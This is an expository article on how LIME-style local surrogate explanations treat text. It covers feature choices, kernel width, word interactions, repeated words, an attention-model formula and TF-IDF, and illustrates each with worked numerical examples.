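# Choosing text features for local surrogate explanations

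## How a local surrogate explains one prediction about a text

A text classifier gives a text a score for each of several labels, such as the probability that an email is spam or that a film review is positive. Few people can tell why a modern classifier gave a particular score, because the computation uses thousands to billions of learned numbers. A local surrogate explanation accounts for one such score without examining the classifier's internal workings. The method creates many altered versions of the text, records the classifier's score for each, and uses those scores to fit a model simple enough for a person to read. This model is called a local surrogate because it has to approximate the classifier only on texts close to the original.

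The best-known method of this kind is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* and demonstrated it on a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier got 94% of held-out posts right, but the explanation of one of its predictions assigned much of the credit (the share of the prediction attributed to a piece of the text) to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On a new set of web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%.

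LIME remains popular ten years on. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) attributes this to LIME working with any classifier and running faster than an exact computation of SHAP, a related method from game theory. It also notes that LIME's results are known to change from one run to the next. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) found 21,343 papers that cite the original LIME paper and sorted nearly fifty variants by the part of the method each one changes. Only two of those variants are for text alone. AttentionLIME uses a neural network's attention weights to narrow down which altered versions of the text to try, and SS-LIME swaps words for others of similar meaning. Neither changes the features the surrogate takes as input, although the survey lists inadequate features as one reason a surrogate may fail to match its classifier.

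Someone has to choose those inputs, which could be single words, word counts, pairs of words, whole sentences or single characters. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, complain that people tend to reuse the representation from earlier work without asking whether it suits the case. In their view, the representation determines which question the explanation answers, so after a careless choice, even a good explanation can fail to address what anyone wanted to know.

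### Four terms for representing text

A token is one of the units that a program splits a text into. It is often a word, but Sokol and Flach also count word stems and groups of words, which need not be adjacent. Language models commonly use pieces of words as tokens.

A bag of words represents a text by which words it contains, or how often it contains each, and ignores their order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" therefore have the same bag of words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or characters, and a bigram is a run of two. Bigrams preserve some of the order, so they can distinguish these two texts, since only "dog bites man" contains the bigram "dog bites".

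TF-IDF (term frequency-inverse document frequency) replaces a word's count with a weight. The weight increases with how often the word occurs in the text and decreases with how many documents in a reference collection contain it, so "the" gets little weight however often it occurs.

### From one text to a list of coefficients

LIME uses only the outputs of the classifier, which we call f. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes what the LIME software does with a text by default, and the steps below follow that account. The example text is "good plot, good cast, weak ending", and f returns the probability that a review is positive.

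1. List the distinct words. The example has six words, of which five are distinct: "good", "plot", "cast", "weak" and "ending". Write d for this number.
2. Draw how many words to remove: a whole number s from 1 to d, each equally likely. Say it is 2.
3. Draw s of the distinct words at random and delete every occurrence of each. If the draw is "good" and "ending", the text that remains is "plot, cast, weak". Two words went into the draw, but three left the text, since "good" stood there twice. The result is a perturbed text. A row of ones and zeros records what is still in it, here (0, 1, 1, 1, 0). The original text is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1).
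4. Query f with the perturbed text and write down the output. Suppose it is 0.35.
5. Weight the perturbed text by its closeness to the original, so that versions with few deletions count for more.
6. Do this thousands of times, then fit a linear model that predicts f's outputs from the rows of ones and zeros. Its coefficients are the explanation.
7. Show the largest coefficients, positive or negative, usually as a bar chart or as coloured highlights on the text.

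A coefficient of 0.2 for "good" means that the surrogate's prediction is 0.2 higher with "good" in the text than without it. The surrogate is a sum, so the difference is 0.2 whatever other words are present. In f, the effect of "good" may depend on the other words.

The weight in step 5 comes from the cosine distance between the perturbed text's row and the row of ones. Because every entry is 0 or 1, Mardaoui and Garreau could reduce the whole thing to a function of the share of distinct words removed:

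$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The kernel width $\nu$ sets how quickly the weight falls off, and its default on this scale is 0.25. The weights for the five-word example are as follows.

| Distinct words removed | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.0003 |

Deleting "good" reduces a text's closeness to the original by exactly as much as deleting "plot", even if one deletion reverses the review's meaning and the other hardly changes it. The neighbourhood is also broader than "local" suggests. With s drawn uniformly from 1 to d, the average perturbed text has lost slightly more than half of its distinct words. A text that has lost exactly half still has a weight of about 0.5.

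Step 6 is a weighted least-squares problem. Write N for the number of perturbed texts, $x_i$ for the i-th of them, $\pi_i$ for its weight and $z_{ij}$ for the 1 or 0 that records whether word j is still in it. LIME then picks the intercept $\beta_0$ and the coefficients $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_d$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i\Big(f(x_i)-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j^2 .$$

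The bracket is the surrogate's error on one perturbed text. Squaring it makes large errors count disproportionately more than small ones, and the weight makes errors count less on texts far from the original. The last term is a ridge penalty, which pulls all coefficients slightly towards zero. With the default $\lambda = 1$, thousands of perturbed texts and a few dozen distinct words, the penalty makes so little difference that Mardaoui and Garreau set it to zero in their analysis. Along with the coefficients, the software reports the surrogate's fit, which is how closely it reproduces f's outputs on the perturbed texts.

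According to its documentation, the LIME package also defaults to 5,000 perturbed texts, a kernel width of 25 and at most ten words in the explanation of a text. For text, the complexity penalty in the original paper's objective amounts to such a word limit. The software selects the words before it computes the final coefficients. It also splits the text at every character that is not a letter, a digit or an underscore, so "isn't" becomes "isn" and "t", and the explanation may contain a lone "t" instead of the negation.

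The width of 25 is the same setting as the 0.25 above, because the code multiplies the distance by 100. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, give 0.75 as the default width of their LIME baseline, but in the package's documentation 0.75 is the setting for tabular data, where it is multiplied by the square root of the number of columns.

Changing the width can change the sign of a word's coefficient. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, for the same text and model. They know of no principled way to choose the width.

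The number of samples, N, also matters because each run draws different deletions. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the coefficients converge to fixed values as N grows, but their proof does not guarantee stable coefficients at 5,000 samples. The N it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and includes a factor that equals $e^{160}$ at the default width. That N is enough to guarantee stability, but in practice LIME may stabilize with far fewer samples.

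### Removal unit, replacement and explanation features

LIME's default procedure uses words as the unit throughout, both when it deletes parts of the text and when it assigns coefficients. This makes it easy to miss that building a local surrogate for text involves three separate choices.

The removal unit is the text that the method removes as a whole. In the example, the unit was a distinct word, so the method removed all its occurrences together. The unit could also be a character, a phrase, a sentence or a single occurrence of a word.

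The replacement is what goes where the removed text was. By default, LIME puts nothing there, and the remaining words close up. Other methods insert a placeholder or have a language model write something that reads naturally.

The explanation features are the properties of a text that have coefficients in the surrogate. A feature can be the presence of a word, a word's count, the presence of a bigram or the length of the text.

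In *bLIMEy*, Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) similarly argued for separating LIME into parts. They objected that people treat LIME as if it were the only surrogate method, when it is one combination of interchangeable parts. They divided the method into an interpretable representation, a sampling method and a method for generating the explanation. This division does not quite separate the choices above, because for text the interpretable representation determines both what the sampler can remove and what the surrogate can give a coefficient to.

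The unit removed from a text can differ from the features the surrogate uses. Like LIME, ELI5's *TextExplainer* makes 5,000 perturbed texts by deleting words. It then fits its surrogate to counts of single words and bigrams, so a pair of adjacent words can receive its own credit even though the unit of removal is a single word.

An explanation feature need not correspond to a stretch of text that can be deleted. ELI5's tutorial uses an artificial classifier whose answer depends on whether the text has an odd number of characters and whether it contains "medication". With the default features, the surrogate picked up the effect of "medication" but missed the rule about length. Its label matched the classifier's on 79% of held-out perturbed texts, with texts closer to the original counting for more. The tutorial then adds two features to the surrogate, one for odd length and one for even length,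 which raised agreement to 100%. The program still perturbed the text by deleting words, and this changed the length often enough for the surrogate to learn the rule once it had features for it.

The table sets out how four configurations answer the three questions.

| Configuration | Removal unit | Replacement | Explanation features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, default | a word, everywhere it occurs | nothing | presence of each distinct word |
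| LIME, with its bag-of-words option off | a word at one position | the placeholder "UNKWORDZ" | presence of each word at its position |
| ELI5, default | words | nothing | counts of words and bigrams |
| LIME-LLM | a token | text from a language model | presence of each original token |

LIME-LLM keeps the removal unit and explanation features of ordinary LIME but fills the gaps with a language model. This takes more computation than deleting words, and Mihaila and colleagues use only 20 perturbed texts per explanation. They also compute closeness differently, by similarity in meaning.

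LIME's option for turning off the bag of words gives each occurrence of a word its own coefficient and also replaces removed words with "UNKWORDZ" instead of deleting them. The documentation presents the option as a way to account for word order when the classifier relies on bigrams or similar features. If "good" loses half its credit when the bag of words is turned off, the reason might be that its two occurrences now have separate coefficients, or that the classifier f reacts differently to "UNKWORDZ" than to a gap. A reader can't tell which from the explanation alone.

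Comparisons between tools have the same problem. DIANNA's *lime_text*, a wrapper around the LIME package, keeps the width of 25 and the 5,000 samples but turns the bag-of-words option off by default, so two people can both report running LIME with default settings even though they removed different things.

### The model keeps its own features

None of these choices changes the classifier f. The features f computes with, called its model features, may be TF-IDF values, pieces of words or character n-grams, and they stay the same whatever the surrogate uses. Ribeiro and colleagues made this distinction in the original paper, noting that a classifier may compute with word embeddings (long lists of numbers that stand for words) while its explanation uses the presence or absence of words.

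LIME requires a function that takes strings and returns probabilities, so f receives every perturbed text as a string and splits, counts and weights it as it would any other text. Only the surrogate receives the row of ones and zeros. Choosing bigrams or single words as explanation features therefore does not change whether f uses bigrams.

The surrogate's inputs record only whether each word is present or absent. Mardaoui and Garreau's summary of LIME can mislead on this point because it begins with building a TF-IDF transformer, which produces the input to f. In the LIME software, "the model" means the whole chain from string to probability, including TF-IDF.

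In ELI5's main example, the model and the surrogate use very different features. The model takes the TF-IDF weights of words and bigrams, compresses them into 100 numbers, and classifies the text with a support vector machine, which draws a curved boundary between classes. The surrogate is a logistic regression on plain counts. None of its coefficients corresponds to a single quantity inside the model, and none needs to, because the explanation is a claim about how the model's output changes when words are removed. Whether the explanation also shows what the model relied on depends partly on how much the two sets of features differ.

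Removing a word can also change the values f uses for the words that remain. If f uses TF-IDF in its usual normalised form, which scales each text's vector of weights to the same length, deleting one word changes the weights of the others. A coefficient for "plot" reflects both the loss of that word and these changes.

### A model small enough to work by hand

A tiny model can show how a surrogate assigns credit under each choice of features. The model uses only two words, "good" and "not", and returns a sentiment score. The score doesn't need to be a probability, because the surrogate can fit any numbers. The text to explain is "not good".

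| Text | "good" present (g) | "not" present (n) | Score f |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| "good" | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| "not" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One line reproduces the table:

$$f = g - 2gn$$

Here the model returns g − 2gn, where g is 1 if "good" is present and 0 otherwise, and n is defined the same way for "not". The first term adds 1 whenever "good" is present, and the second subtracts 2 only when both words are present. The second term is an interaction, an effect that a combination of words has beyond the sum of their separate effects. On its own, "good" contributes +1 and "not" contributes 0, so their separate effects sum to +1 for "not good", but the model returns −1 because of the interaction.

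The model ignores word order, so "good not" would also score −1. Real classifiers are messier, but they commonly learn this kind of negation. Knab and colleagues use it to illustrate Anchors, a later method from LIME's inventors that explains a prediction with a rule instead of coefficients. In their example, "not" and "good" together form the rule for a negative prediction.

Two removal units give only four versions of the text, including the original, so no sampling is needed and the sums can be checked by hand. Adding "good" raises the score by 1 when "not" is absent and lowers it by 1 when "not" is present. A surrogate whose explanation features are single words has only one coefficient for "good" to cover both cases.

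## Single words as present-or-absent features

The best-fitting coefficient for "good" in the toy model is zero. The surrogate has an intercept and one coefficient per word, and it is fitted to the four versions of "not good" with equal weight. These versions cover every combination of the two words, so each word is present in two and absent in two. In such a balanced set, a word's least-squares coefficient is f's average output with the word minus the average without it.

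When the text contains "good", f returns −1 and +1, which average 0. When it doesn't, f returns 0 both times, so the coefficient for "good" is 0. When the text contains "not", f returns −1 and 0, which average −0.5. When it doesn't, f returns +1 and 0, which average +0.5, so the coefficient for "not" is −1. The intercept is 0.5.

| Text | Score f | Surrogate's prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
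| "not good" | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "good" | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| "not" | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| (empty) | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The squared errors add up to 1, and the squared deviations of f from its average add up to 2. The surrogate therefore leaves half the variance unexplained.

The surrogate gives "good" a coefficient of zero because the word's two opposite effects cancel. Yet no word matters more to the model, since f returns 0 for every text without "good". The surrogate instead puts all the weight on "not", which has no effect on its own. Adding a feature for the pair of words would remove this error, but no choice of coefficients for single words can.

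A zero coefficient can thus mean that f does not depend on a word or that the word's effects cancel. A model that returned 0.5 − n regardless of "good" would get the same two coefficients as the toy model. The two would differ only in fit, which LIME reports as R², the share of variance the surrogate explains. R² is 0.5 for the toy model and 1 for the other.

### What a coefficient averages

For a real text, Mardaoui and Garreau derived an exact formula for the values that the coefficients approach as the number of perturbed texts grows. They depend on f, the text and LIME's settings. To test the formula, Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times on the same review. The coefficients varied widely with 50 perturbed texts per run but stayed close to the formula's values with 8,000.

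The formula is linear in the model f, so if a model's output is the sum of two simpler models' outputs, the coefficients in its explanation are the sums of theirs. This is because least squares computes each coefficient as a weighted sum of the model's outputs, with weights that are fixed for a given set of perturbed texts. Mardaoui and Garreau illustrated this with two random forests (models that average many decision trees). The explanation of the summed model matched the sum of the two explanations up to sampling noise.

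Linearity makes it possible to work out the credit for a complicated model piece by piece, with two restrictions. First, it applies to the numbers that f returns. A logistic regression's probabilities are not sums of separate word effects, because the model adds up its word weights before converting the total into a probability. Second, linearity fails once the software picks the ten words to show, because that choice depends on f as a whole. Mardaoui and Garreau leave this selection step out of their analysis.

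The exact formula is long, but it simplifies for a text with many distinct words and a kernel so wide that all perturbed texts have about the same weight. The coefficient of word j is then approximately

$$\beta_j \approx 3\left(\mathbb{E}[f\mid j]-\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\mathbb{E}[f\mid k]\right)$$

where $\mathbb{E}[f\mid j]$ is f's average output over the perturbed texts that still contain word j. A word gets a high coefficient if f's average is higher with that word present than it typically is with some other word present. (Mardaoui and Garreau's main text omits the factor of 3, which is in their proof.)

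Texts with "food" are compared with texts containing other words, rather than with texts lacking "food", because of how LIME samples. It draws the number of deletions first, so a perturbed text that still contains "food" has probably lost few words, and any other given word remains in it with probability 2/3, against 1/2 overall. A comparison with texts that lack "food" would therefore mix the effect of "food" with the effects of the other words that tend to remain with it. Suppose f returns 1 if "food" is present and 0 otherwise. Its average is 1 over texts with "food" and 2/3 over texts with "service". The difference is 1/3, and three times that is 1, the true effect of "food".

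The coefficient of word j is approximately the average change in f when the word is put back into a perturbed text that lacks it. Texts with about half their words count most in this average. The coefficient therefore differs from the effect of deleting only word j from the original text. Only words in the original text have coefficients, so if a classifier flags an email as spam because it lacks a greeting, no coefficient can show this.

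### Rules that need several words at once

Many models respond to combinations of words. The extreme case is a rule that returns 1 if p particular words are all present and 0 otherwise. Mardaoui and Garreau derived the exact coefficients for such rules. When the kernel is wide and the text is long, the result follows from the approximation above in a few lines.

The share of words that remain in a perturbed text is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the share is u, then p given words are all present with probability $u^p$, and averaging over u gives $1/(p+1)$. One given word is present with probability 1/2. Among texts that contain one of the rule's words, the rule therefore holds with probability $\frac{1}{p+1}\div\frac12=\frac{2}{p+1}$. Among texts that contain some unrelated word, it holds with probability $\frac{2}{p+2}$, because p + 1 words then have to be present together. Three times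 the difference is the coefficient of each word in the rule:

$$3\left(\frac{2}{p+1}-\frac{2}{p+2}\right)=\frac{6}{(p+1)(p+2)}$$

Unrelated words get about zero. The last column of the table comes from the same exact result at LIME's default kernel width of 0.25, also for a long text.

| Words the rule needs | Credit per word, wide kernel | Surrogate's prediction for the full text, wide kernel | Credit per word, default width |
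|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

In the original text, deleting any one of the rule's words takes f from 1 to 0, whatever p is. But each word's coefficient shrinks quickly as p grows, because most perturbed texts lack at least one of the other words, and in those texts the word makes no difference. A word that is necessary for the prediction can therefore have a coefficient of only 0.3. A model that adds 0.3 for each of three words would get the same three coefficients. With ten words in the rule, each would get about 0.05, and a word with a modest independent effect would rank above all of them.

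The surrogate's prediction for the full text also declines. For a three-word rule it is 0.7, although f returns 1. According to LIME's documentation, its fitting routine returns this prediction, and a gap between it and f's output is a sign of interactions that single words can't express.

In a short text, even words that don't affect f get nonzero coefficients. For a text of five distinct words, a wide kernel and a rule that requires two of them to be present, Mardaoui and Garreau's result gives the rule's words 0.45 each and the other three words −0.05 each. The unrelated words get these coefficients because their presence roughly indicates how much of the text is left. The coefficients shrink as the text gets longer. For tables of numbers, LIME provably gives an unused column a coefficient of exactly zero. Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove the equivalent for text, and the five-word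 example shows that it does not hold in general.

Mardaoui and Garreau applied the result to a small decision tree. It returns 1 if a review contains "food", or, failing that, if it contains both "about" and "everything". With 1 for present and 0 for absent, the tree is

$$f=z_{\text{food}}+(1-z_{\text{food}})\,z_{\text{about}}\,z_{\text{everything}}$$

Multiplying out gives three all-or-nothing rules, one for "food" alone, plus one for the pair "about" and "everything", minus one for all three words together. By linearity, each word's total credit is the sum of its credits from the first two rules minus its credit from the third. With a wide kernel, "food" gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, while "about" and "everything" get 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 each.

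Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times with its default settings on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words. The three words had the highest coefficients, with "food" first, and the rest were near zero. At the default width, the theoretical values are about 0.56 for "food" and 0.20 for each of the other two, so the wide-kernel figure for "food" is too high for this experiment. When they repeated the test at widths of 0.05 and 0.35, the coefficients changed slightly and the order stayed the same.

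They regard these explanations as satisfactory because every word in the tree gets clearly positive credit, and words near the root get more. That is a fair standard for finding the words that f uses, but the coefficients do not show the tree's structure. In a review that contains all three words, deleting any one of them leaves f at 1, because either "food" or the pair "everything" and "about" remains. Someone who reads 0.7 as the drop to expect from deleting "food" would therefore be wrong about this review. Nor could they tell from the coefficients that "about" is useless without "everything".

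Their larger tree adds two more terms, one for "bad" alone and one for "bad" together with "character". "Bad" receives more weight because it occurs in both terms. With a wide kernel, the values would be 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for "bad" and 0.5 for "character".

### Kernel width and the sign of a coefficient

A narrower kernel gives more weight to perturbed texts that have lost few words. The texts that count most in a word's average effect keep about half of their words with a wide kernel and about two thirds at LIME's default width. With the narrower kernel, other words are therefore present more often when LIME measures the effect of "good", which changes the credit whenever f contains an interaction.

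Suppose a long review contains the words "not" and "good", and the toy model f scores it as before, with g − 2gn. The first term is a one-word rule and the second is a two-word rule times −2. With a wide kernel, "good" gets 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 and "not" gets −1, the same as in the fit to four versions. At the default width, a two-word rule gives each word a weight of 0.63, so "good" gets 1 − 2 × 0.63, about −0.3, and "not" gets about −1.3. "Good" now looks mildly negative instead of irrelevant, although the model has not changed.

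A small change to the model can make the sign of a coefficient depend on the kernel width. If "not" weakens "good" a little less, so that f = g − 1.8gn and "not good" scores −0.8, the coefficient of "good" is 1 − 1.8 × 0.5 = +0.1 with a wide kernel and about −0.14 at the default width. Both values describe the model correctly, but for different mixtures of perturbed texts. The default width gives more weight to texts that contain "not", where adding "good" lowers the score. A similar interaction could explain why the coefficient of "came" changed sign in Mardaoui and Garreau's experiment.

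In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied a version of LIME for tables of numbers, assuming that f is linear. They found that the coefficients are then proportional to the gradient of f, that is, to how fast the output changes with each input. Even in this easy case, poor parameter choices can make LIME miss important features. Text does not have this problem if f only adds up a contribution from each word present, because the surrogate can then reproduce f exactly at any width. For models with interactions between words, it makes sense to compute the explanation at two or three widths and distrust any word whose coefficient changes sign.

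### Words that occur more than once

In "the food was good but the service was not good", "good" occurs twice, the second time negated. By default, LIME treats both occurrences as one present-or-absent feature with a single coefficient.

Suppose a model takes word order into account by adding 1 for each "good", but subtracting 1 instead if "not" comes directly before it. A sentence with one plain "good" and one "not good" then scores 1 − 1 = 0. Without "not", it scores 2. If a single feature G records whether "good" is present in both places, and n records whether "not" is present, the model's score is f = 2G − 2Gn. When all combinations of present and absent words count equally, the coefficient of "good" is 2 − 2 × 0.5 = +1, that of "not" is −1, and the other words get 0. Coloured highlights would therefore mark both occurrences of "good" as equally positive, including the one in "not good".

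With one switch per position, f is g₁ + g₂ − 2g₂n, where g₁ is the "good" that describes the food and g₂ is the one that describes the service. Their coefficients in the surrogate are +1 and 0, and "not" keeps its −1. The explanation now separates praise for the food from the negated praise for the service, but it still doesn't capture the interaction, since the "good" after "not" has a coefficient of 0 for the same reason as in the toy model.

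Both surrogates leave one third of the variance unexplained, so the fit does not show which explanation is more informative. This is partly because each surrogate is fitted to its own set of perturbed texts. When one switch controls both occurrences of "good", no perturbed text contains one without the other, so treating them alike adds no error.

Whether separate switches help depends on how f handles repeated words. The table compares three models on the same sentence, again with all versions counted equally.

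| What f does | One switch: "good" | One switch per position: food, service |
|---|---|---|
| returns 1 if "good" occurs at all | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| counts how often "good" occurs | 2 | 1, 1 |
| adds 1 per "good", subtracts 1 if "not" precedes it | 1 | 1, 0 |

The single switch gives the same 1 to a model that only checks for "good" and to one that reverses its effect after "not". Separate switches distinguish these models, but they also halve the credit in the first row, where either occurrence alone is enough for f. A reader comparing coefficients across words could conclude that "good" matters half as much as it does, just because the reviewer wrote it twice.

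In the LIME package, the bag-of-words parameter, *bow*, controls whether all occurrences of a word are treated as one feature or each occurrence is treated separately. LIME can also label a word with its positions in the text, and DIANNA returns each word with its importance and its index in the raw text. Without such labels, two bars called "good" in a bar chart would be hard to tell apart. According to ELI5's documentation, its position-dependent option is more powerful than its default of words and bigrams, though the two can give similar results in practice.

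Giving each position its own switch also means more coefficients to estimate. The example sentence has seven distinct words but ten positions, so under the ninth-power rule in Mardaoui and Garreau's theorem, guaranteeing stable coefficients would take about 25 times as many samples. They suspect that this dependence is much too pessimistic, since the coefficients in their experiments did not become much less stable in longer texts. It is still worth checking whether two runs agree when a long document has many repetitions.

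### A formula for an attention model

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) derives LIME's coefficients for a model that is closer to today's language models than presence rules and trees are. The model is a small network with attention, the mechanism that transformers use to combine information from different tokens. It has a single layer with several attention heads. Each head gives every token a weight α, its attention, and a list of numbers v, its value. The head averages the values using the weights, and a final linear layer W turns the result into a number. The score is the average of these numbers over all heads, and a positive score means a positive review.

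For one head, their approximation for the coefficient of a token at a given position is

$$\beta \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\,W\left(\alpha v-\alpha_h v_h\right)$$

where $\alpha_h$ and $v_h$ are the attention and value of the "unknown word" token if it stood at the same position. The coefficient therefore compares what the word contributes to the score with what a placeholder would contribute in its place. A word gets almost no credit if its contribution resembles the placeholder's, even if that contribution is large. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the placeholder needs careful choice.

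The factor 3/2 looks too large. The derivation behind it assumes that every number of deletions is equally likely, even among perturbed texts that still contain the word. Mardaoui and Garreau calculated that such texts have usually lost fewer words. With their probabilities the factor is 1, as it should be for contributions that add up. The factor does not affect how words rank within an explanation.

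Lopardo and colleagues derived the formula mainly to compare LIME with attention weights, which some researchers use as explanations. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show that a word counts against a label. They also leave out the final layer. If that layer turns a token's value into zero, the token has no effect on the score through that value, however much attention it gets. LIME's coefficients account for the final layer because LIME is fitted only to the final score. In the paper's sentiment analysis example, all the methods rated "questionable" as highly significant, but the attention weights ranked "popular" first. Only LIME and one of the gradient-based methods marked "questionable" as negative.

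The formula depends on strong assumptions. The model has one layer, and approximation errors could accumulate over several. The text must be long, but much shorter than the model's maximum input. All tokens must be distinct, so a switch per word is the same as a switch per position. The proof fails if tokens repeat, because removing a frequent word changes many terms of the attention calculation at once, but Lopardo and colleagues conjecture that a few repetitions do no harm. Their analysis also assumes that a removed word leaves an "unknown word" token behind, although LIME's documentation describes this only for the setting with the bag of words turned off.

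They compared the formula with the LIME package's output on reviews that contained repeated words, including one with 99 tokens and 71 distinct words, and describe the match as very good. Over the whole test set, the average distance between the formula's coefficients and LIME's was 0.808, with a standard deviation of 0.219. This distance covers all the words of a review together, so its meaning depends on how large the coefficients are, and it is not enough on its own to show that individual words get the right credit.

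The analysis also treats words and tokens as the same thing. LIME would remove "unwatchable" as one word, while a language model may process it as "un", "watch" and "able". Lopardo and colleagues leave the effect of this mismatch on the coefficients to future work.

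## TF-IDF weights in the model and in the explanation

When f uses TF-IDF, a word's frequency and rarity affect the score, and a surrogate with present-or-absent features has to fold both into one coefficient. In the normalised version that Mardaoui and Garreau analyse, word j has the value

$$\phi_j=\frac{m_jv_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k m_k^2v_k^2}},\qquad v_j=\ln\frac{C+1}{C_j+1}+1$$

where $m_j$ is the number of times the word occurs in the text, C is the number of documents in the reference collection and $C_j$ is the number of those that contain the word. The factor $v_j$ is the inverse document frequency, or IDF. It has its minimum of 1 for a word that every document contains. The square root is the norm of the text, meaning the length of its vector of weights. Dividing by it makes the squared values of all words add up to 1, so long texts don't get larger values than short ones.

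LIME's surrogate uses only binary features, but a surrogate can also use TF-IDF values, which changes what its coefficients mean.

### TF-IDF in the model, presence in the surrogate

Suppose f is linear, so its score is the sum of $\lambda_j\phi_j$ over all words, where $\lambda_j$ is the weight the model learned for word j. The contribution of word j to the score is $\lambda_j\phi_j$. Mardaoui and Garreau showed that LIME's coefficient is approximately

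$$\beta_j\approx1.36\,\lambda_j\phi_j$$

The credit LIME gives a word is thus proportional to the word's contribution, but about a third larger. It is larger because LIME measures a word's effect mostly in texts that have already lost other words. Deleting words reduces the norm, which increases the values of the words that remain.

The number follows from the wide-kernel approximation for single words. Among perturbed texts that still contain word j, the average text has lost a third of its squared weight. Its norm is then √(2/3), or 0.82, of the original, so the value of word j is 1.22 times what it was. LIME compares these texts with texts that contain some other given word. Word j is present in two thirds of those, and texts with both words have lost a quarter of their squared weight on average, which raises the value of word j by a factor of 1.15. The coefficient is therefore

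$$3\left(1.22-\tfrac23\times1.15\right)\lambda_j\phi_j\approx1.36\,\lambda_j\phi_j$$

Without normalisation, both factors would be 1 and so would the constant.

This derivation assumes that the kernel is wide, that the text has many distinct words, that no word accounts for much of the squared weight, and that f returns the linear score rather than a probability. It also uses the growth at the average loss in place of the average growth, which, as Mardaoui and Garreau note, always gives too low a figure. For a long text whose words all have the same TF-IDF value, the average can be worked out exactly. The constant is then 1.6 with a wide kernel but 1.3 at LIME's default width, which gives less weight to the texts that have lost most of their words. Assuming a wide kernel therefore gives too high a figure at the default width, and this nearly cancels the other error. That probably explains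 why Mardaoui and Garreau found, to their surprise, a very good match at that width on a review with 29 distinct words.

Their formula overestimated the coefficients at a kernel width of 0.05. They attributed this to the wide-kernel assumption and perhaps the ridge penalty. The equal-value calculation suggests that the kernel assumption is the cause, since it gives a constant of about 1.1 at that width.

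The formula can also be inaccurate when most of the $\lambda_j$ have the same sign. Deleting any word raises the values of all the others, so each coefficient also includes the word's effect on the rest of the text. The formula omits these effects because each one is small in a long text, but they can add up. In the extreme case where all words have the same TF-IDF value and the same positive $\lambda$, deleting one word from the full text lowers the score by only about half that word's contribution, because the other words' values rise. The wide-kernel constant is then 0.8 instead of 1.6. Mardaoui and Garreau drew their $\lambda$ at random from a Gaussian distribution, so positive and negative effects could largely cancel, which might not happen in a review full of praise.

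### A rare word and a common word

Suppose a reference collection has 999 reviews, of which 9 contain "sublime" and 499 contain "good". The IDF of "sublime" is ln(1000/10) + 1 = 5.61, and that of "good" is ln(1000/500) + 1 = 1.69. Suppose also that the model's λ is 1 for both words and 0 for all others, and that the review to explain is long, with a norm of 20 when each of the two words occurs once.

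| Review | TF-IDF value of "sublime" | TF-IDF value of "good" | Credit for "sublime" | Credit for "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each word once | 0.280 | 0.085 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| "good" three times | 0.273 | 0.247 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

When "sublime" and "good" each occur once, "sublime" gets about 3.3 times as much credit, although the model learned the same weight for both. The whole difference comes from the IDF. If the reviewer writes "good" three times, its TF-IDF weight before normalisation is 3 × 1.69 = 5.08, and the two words get nearly equal credit. The repetition also raises the norm to 20.6, which slightly reduces the credit for "sublime".

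A bar chart of this explanation has one bar per word. A bar of 0.34 could represent a common word that occurs three times, a rarer word that occurs once, or a word with a large λ, and readers can't tell which from the chart alone.

### TF-IDF values as explanation features

The surrogate can instead take the TF-IDF values of each perturbed text as input, rather than ones and zeros. If f is linear in the same values, the surrogate can reproduce it exactly at any kernel width by setting each coefficient to $\lambda_j$, as long as no penalty interferes. A surrogate that uses only word presence can't do this because it can't represent the changing norm.

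But "sublime" and "good" now both have a coefficient of 1. Anyone who sorts the words by coefficient will conclude that they mattered equally in this review, although "sublime" added 0.280 to the score and "good" added 0.085. The coefficient is how much the score rises per unit of TF-IDF. Only the coefficient times the word's TF-IDF value in this text is comparable to the credit LIME gives, and these products plus the intercept add up to the score.

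The same issue arises when researchers judge explanations against a transparent model. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) trains logistic regressions and linear support vector machines on TF-IDF features, then ranks the words that support or contradict each prediction. It includes only words with a nonzero TF-IDF value in the text. A list of raw coefficients needs this filter because the model has a coefficient for every word in its vocabulary. Multiplying each coefficient by the word's TF-IDF value makes a separate filter unnecessary, since absent words get a score of zero.

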